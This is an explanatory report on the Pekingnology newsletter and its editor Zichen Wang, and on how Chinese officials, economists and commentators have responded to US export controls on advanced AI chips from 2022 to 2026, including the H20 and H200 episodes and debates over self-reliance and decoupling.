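# Pekingnology and Chinese Views of US Chip Export Controls

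## What is Pekingnology, and what were its Chinese sources reacting to?

Pekingnology is an English-language newsletter about Chinese policy. Zichen Wang, a former reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, edits it in Beijing for officials, journalists, academics and investors overseas. It publishes translations of Chinese speeches, articles and government documents, and Wang's own commentary. In October 2022 Wang took the newsletter to the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank. That same month the US government began using export controls to restrict China's access to the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. Chinese officials, economists and company executives have argued about the controls ever since, and Pekingnology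 has brought part of that argument to foreign readers.

Much of the argument is about self-reliance, the Chinese policy aim of making critical technology at home so that foreign governments cannot cut it off. It is also about decoupling, the separation of the US and Chinese economies or technology supply chains, whether by choice or under pressure. China wanted self-reliance in chips before the controls began. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces this aim to a 2014 national policy that called for a world-leading Chinese industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030.

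### Wang, Xinhua and CCG

Wang finished a bachelor's degree in Shandong in 2011 and then spent more than 11 years at Xinhua, 29 months of them in Brussels covering the European Union. He started Pekingnology there in May 2020 as a personal project. On the newsletter's "About" page, Wang writes that it began "within China's state apparatus without official approval" and won a Western readership while Westerners increasingly distrusted anyone with a background in that apparatus. In February 2020, the US State Department formalized this distrust by designating Xinhua and four other Chinese outlets as operatives of the state, which put them under the same rules as foreign missions, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

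Wang left Xinhua for CCG in October 2022 and has been its deputy secretary-general since December 2025. From July 2024 to July 2025, he took leave to study for a master's degree in public policy at Princeton, on a fellowship from the university. Several of the Pekingnology posts that touch on chips or the trade war date from that year, so he chose and introduced them as a student at an American university, on leave from his Beijing employer.

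Henry Huiyao Wang and Mable Lu Miao founded and lead CCG. CCG describes itself as non-governmental and holds consultative status with the United Nations Economic and Social Council. According to Zichen Wang, the Chinese government has no budget for CCG, which is funded by donations, grants and fees for services. Some of those fees come from the public sector. Under his agreement with CCG, Wang remains editor of Pekingnology, and CCG takes no position on what it publishes. The same disclaimer covers The East is Read, a sister newsletter that draws mostly on sources from the Chinese mainland. Wang edits that newsletter too, and Yuxuan Jia has been its associate editor since July 2023.

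### How the posts come about

Chips are one of dozens of topics Pekingnology covers. In the spring and early summer of 2026 it ran posts on industrial subsidies, local governments and electric cars, military activity in the western Pacific, and a purported court document on discrimination that the editors labelled "seemingly credible but unverified".

Pekingnology presents official texts the most plainly. For *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), Wang translated a question and answer from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), kept its Chinese headline and time of publication, and put a short news report above it. Opinion pieces come with a note on why they deserve attention. Pekingnology's *Chairman Rabbit lays out China's six next countermeasures against U.S. "trade war"* (2025) translates a blog post by Ren Yi, a commentator who cited unnamed "sources".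 Wang stated openly that the post was worth taking seriously because Bloomberg and *The Economist* had called Ren well-connected, but this is a weak reason.

Wang cuts more freely elsewhere. In Pekingnology's *What are China's economists publicly advising Beijing on Trump's tariff war*, from April 2025, he excerpted five experts, added his own emphasis, and told readers that they had not reviewed the translations. He went further in August 2022 in *Ren Zhengfei sends chill down Huawei & economy*, which presented an internal memo by the founder of the telecoms company Huawei. The memo's text was unconfirmed, and the business outlet Yicai, which had been the first to publish the fullest version, had already taken it down. Wang removed the parts he thought had little value, added explanations in brackets, and warned readers twice that they were relying on his judgment that the memo was credible.

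Pekingnology now relies heavily on AI. Wang says that AI often produces the first draft of a translation, which people then correct and edit. For commentary, he develops the points and the logic himself and has ChatGPT turn them into a readable draft, since English is not his first language. A post is therefore more reliable for the substance of an argument than for its exact English wording. When the meaning depends on a single word, the Chinese original is a better guide, and Wang often prints the Chinese headline, which makes the original easier to find.

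### What the background lets through

Wang's career inside the system helps him recognize which ministry statements depart from routine and which bloggers have official contacts. He has also caught texts before they disappeared, including the Huawei memo and an October 2025 statement by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech. The Wingtech statement was no longer on the company's official WeChat account when zhangxinyue (2025) quoted it from Pekingnology's copy in an article for the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

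Outside assessments of Pekingnology are short and friendly. CSIS's *A New Generation of Chinese Intellectuals*, a podcast page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls Wang "a rising star amongst Chinese public intellectuals". It put Pekingnology's subscribers at nearly 12,000 and those of The East is Read at 10,000 around the time of Wang's first visit to the United States, made at the State Department's invitation in autumn 2023. It also says Wang had received many internal awards from Xinhua and the Chinese authorities. The Wire China, a business magazine, neutrally describes Pekingnology as a newsletter about policy debates in China and US-China relations. Neither source examines what Wang selects or how accurately he translates it.

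*Bridging the Narrative* (2025), a notice from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives a better idea of how Chinese institutions see the work. It introduces a podcast in which Wang was to discuss why China's narrative remains marginal abroad and how China's voice can be taken seriously. An editor with that purpose has some reason to prefer articulate, moderate Chinese authors to crude ones. The preference cannot be very strict, since Ren Yi's post opens with the claim that Donald Trump has entered "a state of frenzy". Wang also likes to stress his distance from the US and Chinese governments. He introduced a January 2025 post about a call between the two countries' top diplomats by saying that neither the State Department nor China's foreign ministry would like it.

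Chinese censorship is the heavier filter, and it acts before Wang chooses what to translate. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) ranked China 176th of 180 countries in its 2018 press-freedom index and counted dozens of journalists and bloggers in prison. GIJN cautions against treating all Chinese media as propaganda or as answerable to the state, and the economists whom Wang translates do disagree with government policy on debt, housing and consumption. But they do so in public, under their own names and within limits they know well. Wang's use of "publicly" in the headline of his April 2025 post is accurate, because a newsletter built on published texts cannot include advice that economists give in private or objections that nobody dares to print, however fair its editor is.

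### Why AI developers need the chips

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. To train one, a developer runs enormous amounts of text or images through it, repeatedly measuring the errors and adjusting the numbers slightly. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition that can be done at the same time. An AI chip does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Developers wire many chips together, so the speed of the memory and the links between chips matters as well as the speed of the arithmetic. Answering users' questions after training takes the same kind of hardware.

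A developer with weaker chips can use more of them, but this takes more money, electricity and engineers' time. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) said that the Chinese internet company Tencent had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, chips that the American company Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US rules for China. The committee estimated that the training almost certainly took computing clusters equivalent to about 4,550 H20s or more. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line, and moving a model from Nvidia's chips to domestic ones also takes engineering work.

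Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. These shares are estimates, and the article argues a strong thesis, as its title shows, but they explain why Washington chose chips as a way to put pressure on China.

### The US controls, 2022 to 2026

The first sign of the new US export controls came on 1 September 2022, when limits on the high-end AI chips that Nvidia and AMD could sell to China became public. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* treats these limits as a partial glimpse of the policy that followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justified the policy by citing China's use of advanced chips in weapons, military decision-making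 and surveillance.

The October 2022 rule worked on two fronts. It required licences for advanced chips, for computers containing them, and for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and it reached some products made outside the United States. It also went after China's ability to make such chips itself. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any factory in China that produced chips beyond set thresholds:

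- logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a smaller number means finer manufacturing)
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

The bureau would by default refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge applications for foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans could no longer support advanced chip production at certain Chinese plants without a licence. This manufacturing half of the rule affects self-reliance most directly, because it restricts what China needs to make its own replacements for the goods restricted by the other half.

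On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department revised the rule. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *China protests Biden's 'improper' new chip controls* (2023), officials would now monitor chips that fell below the thresholds but might still have military uses. The revision also expanded the list of controlled chipmaking equipment and extended the chip limits to companies headquartered in Macao or in any country under a US arms embargo, to stop buyers from getting around the controls. MOFCOM protested the next day.

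Another round of controls followed on 2 December 2024. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists eight major actions, including country-wide limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and a longer list of restricted manufacturing tools. By then, even supporters of the policy had doubts. ChinaTalk, an American newsletter, called the 2022 rule excellent and credited the 2023 update with closing major loopholes, but judged that the controls were failing to slow China's progress in making advanced chips.

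The second Trump administration tightened the rules, then reversed itself. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which stopped Nvidia's sales of the chip. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences. S&P Global noted that Washington had also just lifted its May restrictions on chip-design software. In the statement that Wang translated, MOFCOM replied that Washington had acted on the H20 on its own initiative. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interpreted the reversal as an attempt to return to the pre-October 2022 policy, with China still dependent on American technology, and doubted that Beijing would go along.

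China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over the H20's security. In August, Washington allowed H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, according to a timeline that the Chinese business publication Caixin (2026) labelled as AI-generated. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been sending companies notices discouraging use of the chip, most strongly for government and security work.

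In December 2025 Washington cleared the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) expected Chinese cloud companies to buy it aggressively, although it trails Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. 德正 (2026), in a report for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service based on Reuters, said the H200 performs about six times as well as the H20 and the US government takes a 25% cut. Reportedly, Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s at $27,000 each, worth about $54 billion in total, and Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

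H200 deliveries came slowly. In March, Caixin's *Nvidia Restarts Production of H200 Chips for China, Jensen Huang Says* (2026) quoted Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the company had its US licence and that orders were advancing. Two months later he accompanied Trump on a state visit to China, and Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026) reported that the company still did not know whether the sales would happen. The first sizeable shipments seem to have arrived in August. Spheron (2026), a computing vendor whose blog relies on other outlets' reporting, says that ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 chips each, about 13% of the 75,000 that the US licence allows each company. It also says that Beijing approves purchases case by case. The figures need better confirmation, but they match what happened with the H20.

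Relations had worsened again. In early August, *'No choice but to take necessary countermeasures'* (Wu and Leung, 2026) reported Chinese sanctions in retaliation for new US trade restrictions. Later that month BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, described the basic position as unchanged: Nvidia, AMD and Intel may not sell China their most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has restricted exports of its high-end chipmaking machines. Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China's AI Chip Boom* (2026) reported that demand for AI computing power in China had grown 417% in a year, while supply had grown 128%. Chinese chipmakers could sell everything they produced. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of that summer's AI conference in Shanghai, reported that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as Chinese companies'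 main grievance.

### The Pekingnology posts on the subject

Pekingnology's coverage of these events is patchy. Only one post, the H20 report of 18 July 2025, deals directly with the controls. The Huawei memo appeared on 23 August 2022, six weeks before the October rule, and concerns a company already under US sanctions. The posts by Ren Yi and the five economists, from 8 and 11 April 2025, are about tariffs, but they include views on technology, retaliation and decoupling that are relevant to chips.

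Three other posts are only loosely related to the subject. On 27 January 2025, as Nvidia's shares were plunging over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Wang published *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020* on Pekingnology, a talk given two years before the controls. *Dutch govt accused of freezing operations of Chinese semiconductor giant's chipmaker Nexperia*, published on 12 October 2025, is about chips but concerns an action by the Dutch government. On 2 August 2026, Pekingnology ran a long essay by the economist Xu Gao on investment, which gives AI as a reason to build more power stations.

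The gap falls between October 2022 and the end of 2024, when the US issued the original rule, its 2023 revision and the December 2024 additions. Pekingnology's list of its most popular posts, as of spring 2025, includes pieces from those years on Russia, the South China Sea and the treatment of Chinese students at the US border, but no title about chip controls. Less-read posts may have covered the subject. The available evidence of the first Chinese reactions to the controls comes from other outlets, and Pekingnology's material on them dates mainly from 2025.

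## How has Pekingnology reported Beijing's official position?

Pekingnology's H20 post of 18 July 2025 arose from a dispute over why Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in China again. US officials described the decision as part of a trade deal with Beijing, but MOFCOM gave a different account, which Wang translated the same day.

### Lutnick's claim

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, explained the decision to Reuters on 15 July: "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." He meant an agreement to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors. He gave no further detail, according to the Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). In an interview with the business channel CNBC, which the hardware news site Wccftech transcribed, he said the Biden administration had let China buy these chips the year before and the Trump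 administration had then held them up. But "in the magnets deal with the Chinese, we told them" that sales would start again.

This was awkward for Beijing because it suggested that China had eased its controls on rare earths in return for a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. Comments by Lutnick and other US officials were also spreading on Chinese social media, according to *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, a post on Geopolitechs, another newsletter about Chinese technology policy. Many Chinese readers concluded that Washington was allowing a downgraded chip into China to hold Huawei back.

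On 15 July the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, said that the ministry generally did not comment on individual companies, and repeated that China opposed using technology and trade as weapons. The commerce ministry's reply on 18 July was much more specific. It came during a friendly visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, had received the day before. In a separate statement that day, reported by Invest in China, the commerce ministry quoted Huang's praise for the Chinese market.

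### The ministry's answer

MOFCOM published its reply as a spokesperson's answer to a question that contained two American claims. One was that the H20 approval was part of the trade negotiations. The other was that Huawei and other Chinese firms already made equivalent chips, and that the United States wanted to keep China from replacing its imports completely.

The ministry first said that since the June trade talks in London, the two governments had settled the details of a "London framework" and started to carry it out. China was approving export applications for controlled goods that met its legal criteria, and in early July the United States had "reciprocally lifted the restrictions on China" that the two sides had discussed. The ministry did not name the goods on either side, but China's presumably included rare earths, and the US restrictions probably included those on chip-design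 software, which Washington had just lifted. By the ministry's account, both governments were already carrying out the framework before Nvidia made its announcement.

The ministry turned to the H20 only after this. In Pekingnology's translation, it had "taken note that Washington has now taken the initiative to announce" that it would authorize sales. The ministry did not explicitly welcome the decision, and immediately went on to ask the United States to abandon its zero-sum mentality and remove more of its restrictions on trade and technology.

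The ministry used its harshest language about US action against Huawei. It said that in May the United States had issued new export-control guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips, using administrative power to distort fair competition and harming Chinese companies. This complaint went beyond the usual objection that Washington was refusing to sell American chips, because it concerned Chinese ones. It was also the closest the ministry came to addressing the second American claim, though it neither confirmed nor denied that Huawei could match the H20.

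In the short news report above the translation, Wang left out both the Ascend complaint and the request for further concessions. He led with the disagreement, which he described as a "stark contrast" to Lutnick's comments. Xinhua emphasized the request instead, in a report that China Daily published as *China urges US to remove more trade restrictions following Nvidia chip nod* (2025). Foreign trade publications also put the request in their headlines, as in MLex's *China urges US to remove remaining trade restrictions after Nvidia chip approval* (2025). Wang's choice was probably the better news judgment, because MOFCOM constantly asks Washington to lift restrictions but seldom contradicts a US cabinet member's account of a deal within days. But anyone who read only his summary would have missed what angered the ministry most.

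### Did the ministry deny that the H20 was in the deal?

Wang's headline was "U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says". In the subtitle, he wrote that Beijing "clarifies its deal with Washington didn't include" the chip and that it was disputing Lutnick's comments. The ministry did not name Lutnick or explicitly state that the H20 was outside the London framework.

Asked whether the H20 approval was part of the negotiations, the ministry strongly implied that it was not. It described what the negotiations had produced, dated the American concessions to early July, and presented the approval as a later step that Washington had taken by itself.

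Wang's headline is a little stronger than his own translation of the ministry's answer. In the headline, the United States approved H20 sales on its own initiative, which means that nobody else prompted it. His translation has the United States taking the initiative to announce the approval, which means only that it moved first. Wang gave the answer only in English, though he printed the ministry's Chinese headline, which neutrally describes a response to questions about the approval. Other translations support his wording of the answer. Xinhua's version has "taken the initiative to announce the approval", the research firm Trivium China has "took the initiative to state that it will approve", and Export Compliance Daily's *China Calls on US to 'Continue' Reversing Export Controls After H20s* (2025) has "taken the initiative to approve".

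Other specialists read the statement similarly. Trivium China's *China denies asking for Nvidia H20 chip approval* (2025) reports a denial in its title, but its text more carefully describes the ministry as "implying" a unilateral American decision. Geopolitechs recommended Pekingnology's post with a note that Beijing had "clarified that the H20 ban lift is not part of the London deal". The ministry very likely wanted to give this impression.

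An implication still commits the ministry to less than a denial would, because the ministry could later admit that the H20 had come up in London without contradicting itself. Lutnick's version may not conflict with the ministry's. On CNBC he described something the Americans had told the Chinese, but he did not say the Chinese had asked for it. If US negotiators offered the H20 unprompted, both accounts could be true. Wang's subtitle rules this out, but readers can still see the possibility in his full translation.

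### From protest to discouragement

In the H20 statement, MOFCOM made the same kind of complaint that Chinese officials had made since the controls began, that Washington was wrongly withholding technology and should stop. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the October 2022 rule the day after its release. Jeong's *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"* reports that Mao accused the United States of abusing export controls and said that it would not stop China's development.

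The China Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade group, followed with a statement within a week. It called the rule arbitrary and discriminatory, warned of uncertainty in the global supply chain, and urged Washington to return to trade negotiations for the sake of millions of semiconductor workers. *Tech war*, Deng's article in the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the association issued the statement in both Chinese and English. The association was evidently hoping to persuade people abroad. The article doesn't mention any advice to Chinese companies to stop buying American chips.

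That advice came in December 2024, after Washington announced another round of controls and added more than 140 Chinese companies to a trade restriction list. MOFCOM's protest was conventional. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control measures* (2024) reports that the ministry called the measures economic coercion and accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. The next day, 3 December, four Chinese industry associations separately encouraged companies to reconsider buying American chips and look for other suppliers. The semiconductor association wrote that American chips were "no longer safe and reliable" and that Chinese industries would have to be cautious about buying them, because customers cannot depend on goods that Washington may cut off at any time. It also invited companies in other countries to become reliable suppliers, so it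 was not yet asking China to make everything itself.

These were formally the views of trade groups, but CSET's *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Communist Party controls every industry association in China. CSET therefore treats the coordinated statements as a sign of the leadership's thinking. Using associations also let the government warn companies off American chips while its own ministry kept objecting to the limits on their sale.

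On 31 July 2025, less than two weeks after MOFCOM's H20 statement, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 and submit documents. It was concerned that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. It also cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. In May, two members of Congress had introduced a bill to require such features, but it had not advanced and was not evidence that the H20 already had them. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor.

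The regulator's argument, whether or not it was sincere, gave Chinese officials a reason to refuse a chip that Washington had just cleared for sale to China. In the following weeks, the authorities sent companies the notices against using H20s that Bloomberg Government reported in August. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) reports that in September the regulator told ByteDance, Baidu and other large companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. Days earlier, Chinese officials had announced that Nvidia had broken antitrust law by failing to keep promises it made when it bought an Israeli-American networking company in 2020.

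Pekingnology appears not to have covered the associations' statements, the summons or the guidance to companies. This gap matters most for the summer of 2025, when readers who relied on Pekingnology alone would have seen Beijing urge Washington to lift more restrictions but missed Beijing's turn against the chip that Washington had just cleared for export.

### The H200

Beijing's reaction to the H200 offer in December 2025 was quieter still. According to Caixin Global (2025), Trump wrote that he had told Xi Jinping about the offer and that Xi had "responded positively". The next day the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said only that China had noticed the reports and favoured cooperation that benefited both countries. ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale* describes this answer as extremely understated, in contrast to the lively argument among Chinese commentators about whether to buy the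 chips. Pekingnology does not seem to have posted about this exchange either.

Officials were much firmer in private. In early January 2026 they reportedly asked some technology companies to halt H200 orders, which Fortune (2026) described as a possible prelude to a requirement to buy domestic chips. According to a later Reuters report summarized by The American Bazaar, officials went further, telling customs agents that H200s were not allowed into the country and telling companies to buy them only when necessary. One Reuters source called this "basically a ban for now". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) gives university research labs as an example of an acceptable buyer and calls the instruction deliberately vague. The vagueness allowed the government to relax or tighten the policy without announcing anything.

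By July officials had moved from a near-ban to rationing. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) describes a reported plan to let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other leading companies import fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than half of what they had requested. The companies could use the chips to train models only on public data, and would have to run the finished models on Chinese processors. This would give developers American hardware where they most lacked a substitute and leave the rest of the market to domestic chipmakers. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, interprets the policy similarly.

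Almost all of this guidance is known only from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and officials did not confirm it when asked. At a press conference in July 2026, a journalist asked MOFCOM whether Nvidia had sold H200s in China and whether China planned to buy more. The spokesperson, He Yadong, replied that he was not aware of the situation, according to *美国称英伟达H200芯片卖给了中国* (雪花, 2026), an article on the Chinese gaming site 3DM. The reports are still consistent with one another, and the movement of the chips supports them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from November, put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. Companies plainly wanted more H200s than Beijing would let in, since a server with eight of the chips cost more than 6 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market, about three times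 as much as a year earlier.

The same story reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had still ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Official discouragement has therefore been selective and has not ended the companies' dependence on Nvidia.

Beijing also continued to protest US restrictions. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to prevent Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors, through subsidiaries abroad. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that MOFCOM's He Yongqian responded on 4 June by again accusing Washington of using national security as a pretext. At the time, Beijing was holding back the H200. The two positions can be reconciled, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to be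 free of American restrictions but also wants to decide how far they rely on American chips.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, puts sales of these products to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that would be roughly 90,000 H200s, a small fraction of the two million that Chinese firms had reportedly ordered. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked the foreign ministry about the halt the next day, Guo Jiakun replied that China had already explained its position on American chip exports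 many times.

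## What have Chinese economists and commentators argued about self-reliance and decoupling?

Chinese officials asked Washington for more chips while discouraging companies from buying them, and seldom explained in public how far China should depend on American technology. Academics and commentators have been more open. Some want China to build a complete chip industry of its own, while others want it to keep trading and investing abroad. People on both sides have also favoured retaliation.

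### The tariff posts of April 2025

Pekingnology's two collections of advice from April 2025 respond to Donald Trump's tariffs, and neither mentions chips or export controls. Most of the five economists in its round-up wanted to replace lost exports with spending at home. In a video blog for the general public, David Daokui Li of Tsinghua University said that exports had fallen from around 30% of China's GDP in 2008 to 17%, and that direct exports to the United States made up only 3% to 4%. Li thought the government could borrow another 10 trillion yuan or more and use it to subsidize shoppers.

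This reasoning applies better to tariffs than to chip controls. A government can make up for lost exports by getting its own people to buy more, but extra spending doesn't quickly replace a foreign supplier whose product no domestic company can make.

Robin Xing, Morgan Stanley's chief China economist, proposed that within five years China should drop its tariffs on every country except the United States and stop subsidizing its industries. Taken literally, this would end state support for China's chip industry, though Xing did not discuss that consequence in the excerpt. Hua Sheng of Southeast University mentioned AI only in passing, saying that DeepSeek's rise had helped the stock market. Yao Yang, then at Peking University, was the only one of the five to discuss technology transfer between countries, and he was referring to transfers from China to the United States.

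The round-up also quotes the economist Lu Feng, who recommended reforms to rural land and household registration. Pekingnology printed his name only in Latin letters, but he is a professor at Peking University's National School of Development, so he is probably 卢锋. A different Lu Feng, 路风, is a political economist at the same university's School of Government and has published a detailed plan for the chip industry.

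Ren Yi, who blogs as Chairman Rabbit, was more combative. In the post that Pekingnology translated, he expected Beijing to pick specific targets instead of raising tariffs on all American goods. It could suspend cooperation on fentanyl and restrict imports of American soybeans, sorghum, poultry and films. He favored targeting farm goods because they come mainly from Republican states. He also suggested shutting American companies out of government procurement and limiting the work of American law firms and consultancies, since the United States had a services trade surplus with China of about $27 billion in 2024.

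In his sixth measure, the one closest to technology, Ren suggested that the authorities could investigate what American companies earned from their intellectual property in China, which he regarded as monopoly profit. The antitrust finding against Nvidia five months later was a similar kind of pressure, though Ren named neither the company nor its industry. He also did not mention rare earths, although Beijing introduced export controls on them the same month as his post, and those controls soon worried Washington more than any other measure. He wrote that decoupling was "absolutely not China's goal" but a necessary response for the time being.

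### Lu Feng's plan for a domestic chip industry

The fullest argument for self-reliance comes from outside Pekingnology. Lu Feng (路风) (2023), in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, argued that China already had companies in almost every part of the chip supply chain, but that they did business with foreign firms instead of with one another. CSIS, which published the translation, dates the Chinese original to 5 December 2022, although its first sentence describes 2023 as already under way.

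Lu gave several examples. Ten years earlier, the chipmaker SMIC got most of its orders from overseas because Chinese chip designers thought its technology was not advanced enough. HiSilicon, Huawei's design company, ordered its chips from TSMC in Taiwan. When the equipment maker AMEC built China's first chip-etching machines, mainland factories did not buy them, and AMEC had to establish itself by selling to Taiwanese companies. Chinese factories started to order domestic equipment and materials only after US sanctions hit them. In Lu's account, the sanctions created demand that years of Chinese industrial policy had not.

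Lu blamed that failure on what he called a system of following others. The state paid for individual technologies, mostly at universities and research institutes, and judged them against what foreign companies could already do. A project could meet its technical target without any Chinese factory using the result. He contrasted this with the electric car industry, where many companies were developing their own products and so had a reason to try new Chinese technology.

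Lu proposed instead that Chinese factories first remove American equipment and materials from their production lines, using Japanese, South Korean and European products alongside Chinese ones. They would then replace the remaining foreign products, though Lu did not insist on 100% domestic production where there was no danger of being cut off. He wanted to begin at 28 nanometres, well behind the most advanced chips, because he thought China could build a fully independent line at that level and use the experience to reach 14 nanometres. A new body answering directly to the Communist Party's leadership would coordinate the work, as an earlier one did for China's atomic bombs, missiles and nuclear submarines. Companies would carry out the projects, and success would mean making products that could compete on price and performance.

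Lu did not propose that China cut itself off. In an interview on the same ideas, reposted by the newsletter csloh, he rejected the phrase "internal circulation" for his plan, saying that chipmakers have to sell worldwide to bring down their costs.

He also thought older chips could give China leverage. According to his figures, processes below 10 nanometres made up 2% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2021, while those at 28 nanometres and above made up nearly 61%. Cars mostly use older chips. If Chinese companies captured most of the market for them, Beijing could respond to a US block on advanced chips by withholding the older ones that American carmakers need.

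He Pengyu, a former student of Lu's, updated the argument in January 2025 in *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.*, pointing to the example of Japan. Japanese calculator companies in the 1960s and 1970s could not get reliable chips from American suppliers, which were more interested in mainframe computers, so they turned to Japanese chipmakers and constantly pressed them for lower prices and faster delivery. The chipmakers learned to produce cheaply with few defects, adopted a low-power technology that most American companies had neglected, and by 1986 dominated the world market for memory chips. China had some of the same momentum. Chinese-owned companies made only 5% of the world's chips in 2020, but in an introduction to the translation, the researcher Kyle Chan gave a forecast that China would have 39% of the capacity for older chips by 2027.

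For AI, the biggest problem with the plan is that a 28-nanometre chip is a poor substitute for the ones Nvidia sells. By Lu's own figures, advanced chips brought in half of TSMC's revenue in 2021. The October 2022 rule begins to restrict equipment for many logic chips at 14 nanometres, so Chinese factories would need domestic machines to move from 28 to 14 nanometres. Japan is a less encouraging precedent here because it was an American ally and Washington was not trying to deny it the machines for its next generation of chips.

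China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, described China's search for economic security as costly in introducing an essay by Nicholas Borst on the "whole-of-nation" campaign. Chan noted that the US and Europe were worried about a glut of older Chinese chips and that Washington was preparing tariffs on them, which would weaken a strategy built on selling in large volumes. He Pengyu dismissed the worry about overcapacity and argued that China should not restrain its expansion.

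Chinese governments have since adopted part of Lu's remedy by paying customers to choose domestic suppliers. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reported that the Yizhuang development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese AI chips and 30% if it uses foreign ones. The subsidy helps Chinese chipmakers find buyers, but it can't by itself increase how many chips they can make. Caixin Global (2025) noted that tech companies turned partly to domestic chips after the H20 freeze in April 2025, but that limited production capacity kept Nvidia's products relevant in the short term.

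### Yao Yang's case for openness

The economist Yao Yang has argued that overly strong Chinese calls for technological autonomy aggravated American decoupling. He made the argument in an interview with the Chinese site Guancha, which the translation newsletter Sinification summarized in *PKU Economist Yao Yang on US-China Tech War and China's Economy*. He thought China was quite capable of making low-end and mid-range chips itself, and he suggested countering the US crackdown by promoting free trade and building stronger ties with Japan and Europe. The interview predates his move from Peking University to Shanghai in May 2025.

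The two Pekingnology posts that feature Yao are about technology leaving China. In the April round-up, he discussed American demands that Chinese companies invest in the United States, form joint ventures and hand over technology. Many people in China objected, but Yao took the demands as a compliment, since China had required the same of foreign companies when its technology was backward. He did not think China would lose its lead by agreeing. American carmakers had typically introduced a new model every five years, he said, while Chinese carmakers now did so almost every year, and a company that moves so fast has less to fear from sharing its current designs. He also hoped that opening the domestic market would force through difficult reforms, as joining the World Trade Organization had done.

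Yao Yang developed this in a speech in Shanghai on 26 June 2025. Pekingnology's *Yao Yang calls for homegrown confidence and openness* (2025) reports that he placed Chinese technology in the world's second tier, behind only the United States, and urged China to stop treating its transfer to Europe as a matter of national security. He argued that Chinese companies abroad would be more welcome if they let their technology take root locally. He also said they had capital to invest, since China's trade surplus was nearly $1 trillion in 2024. China's overseas assets were only about half its GDP, while Japan's were more than twice its GDP. Yao expected Chinese companies to build "another 'China' abroad" over the next two or three decades.

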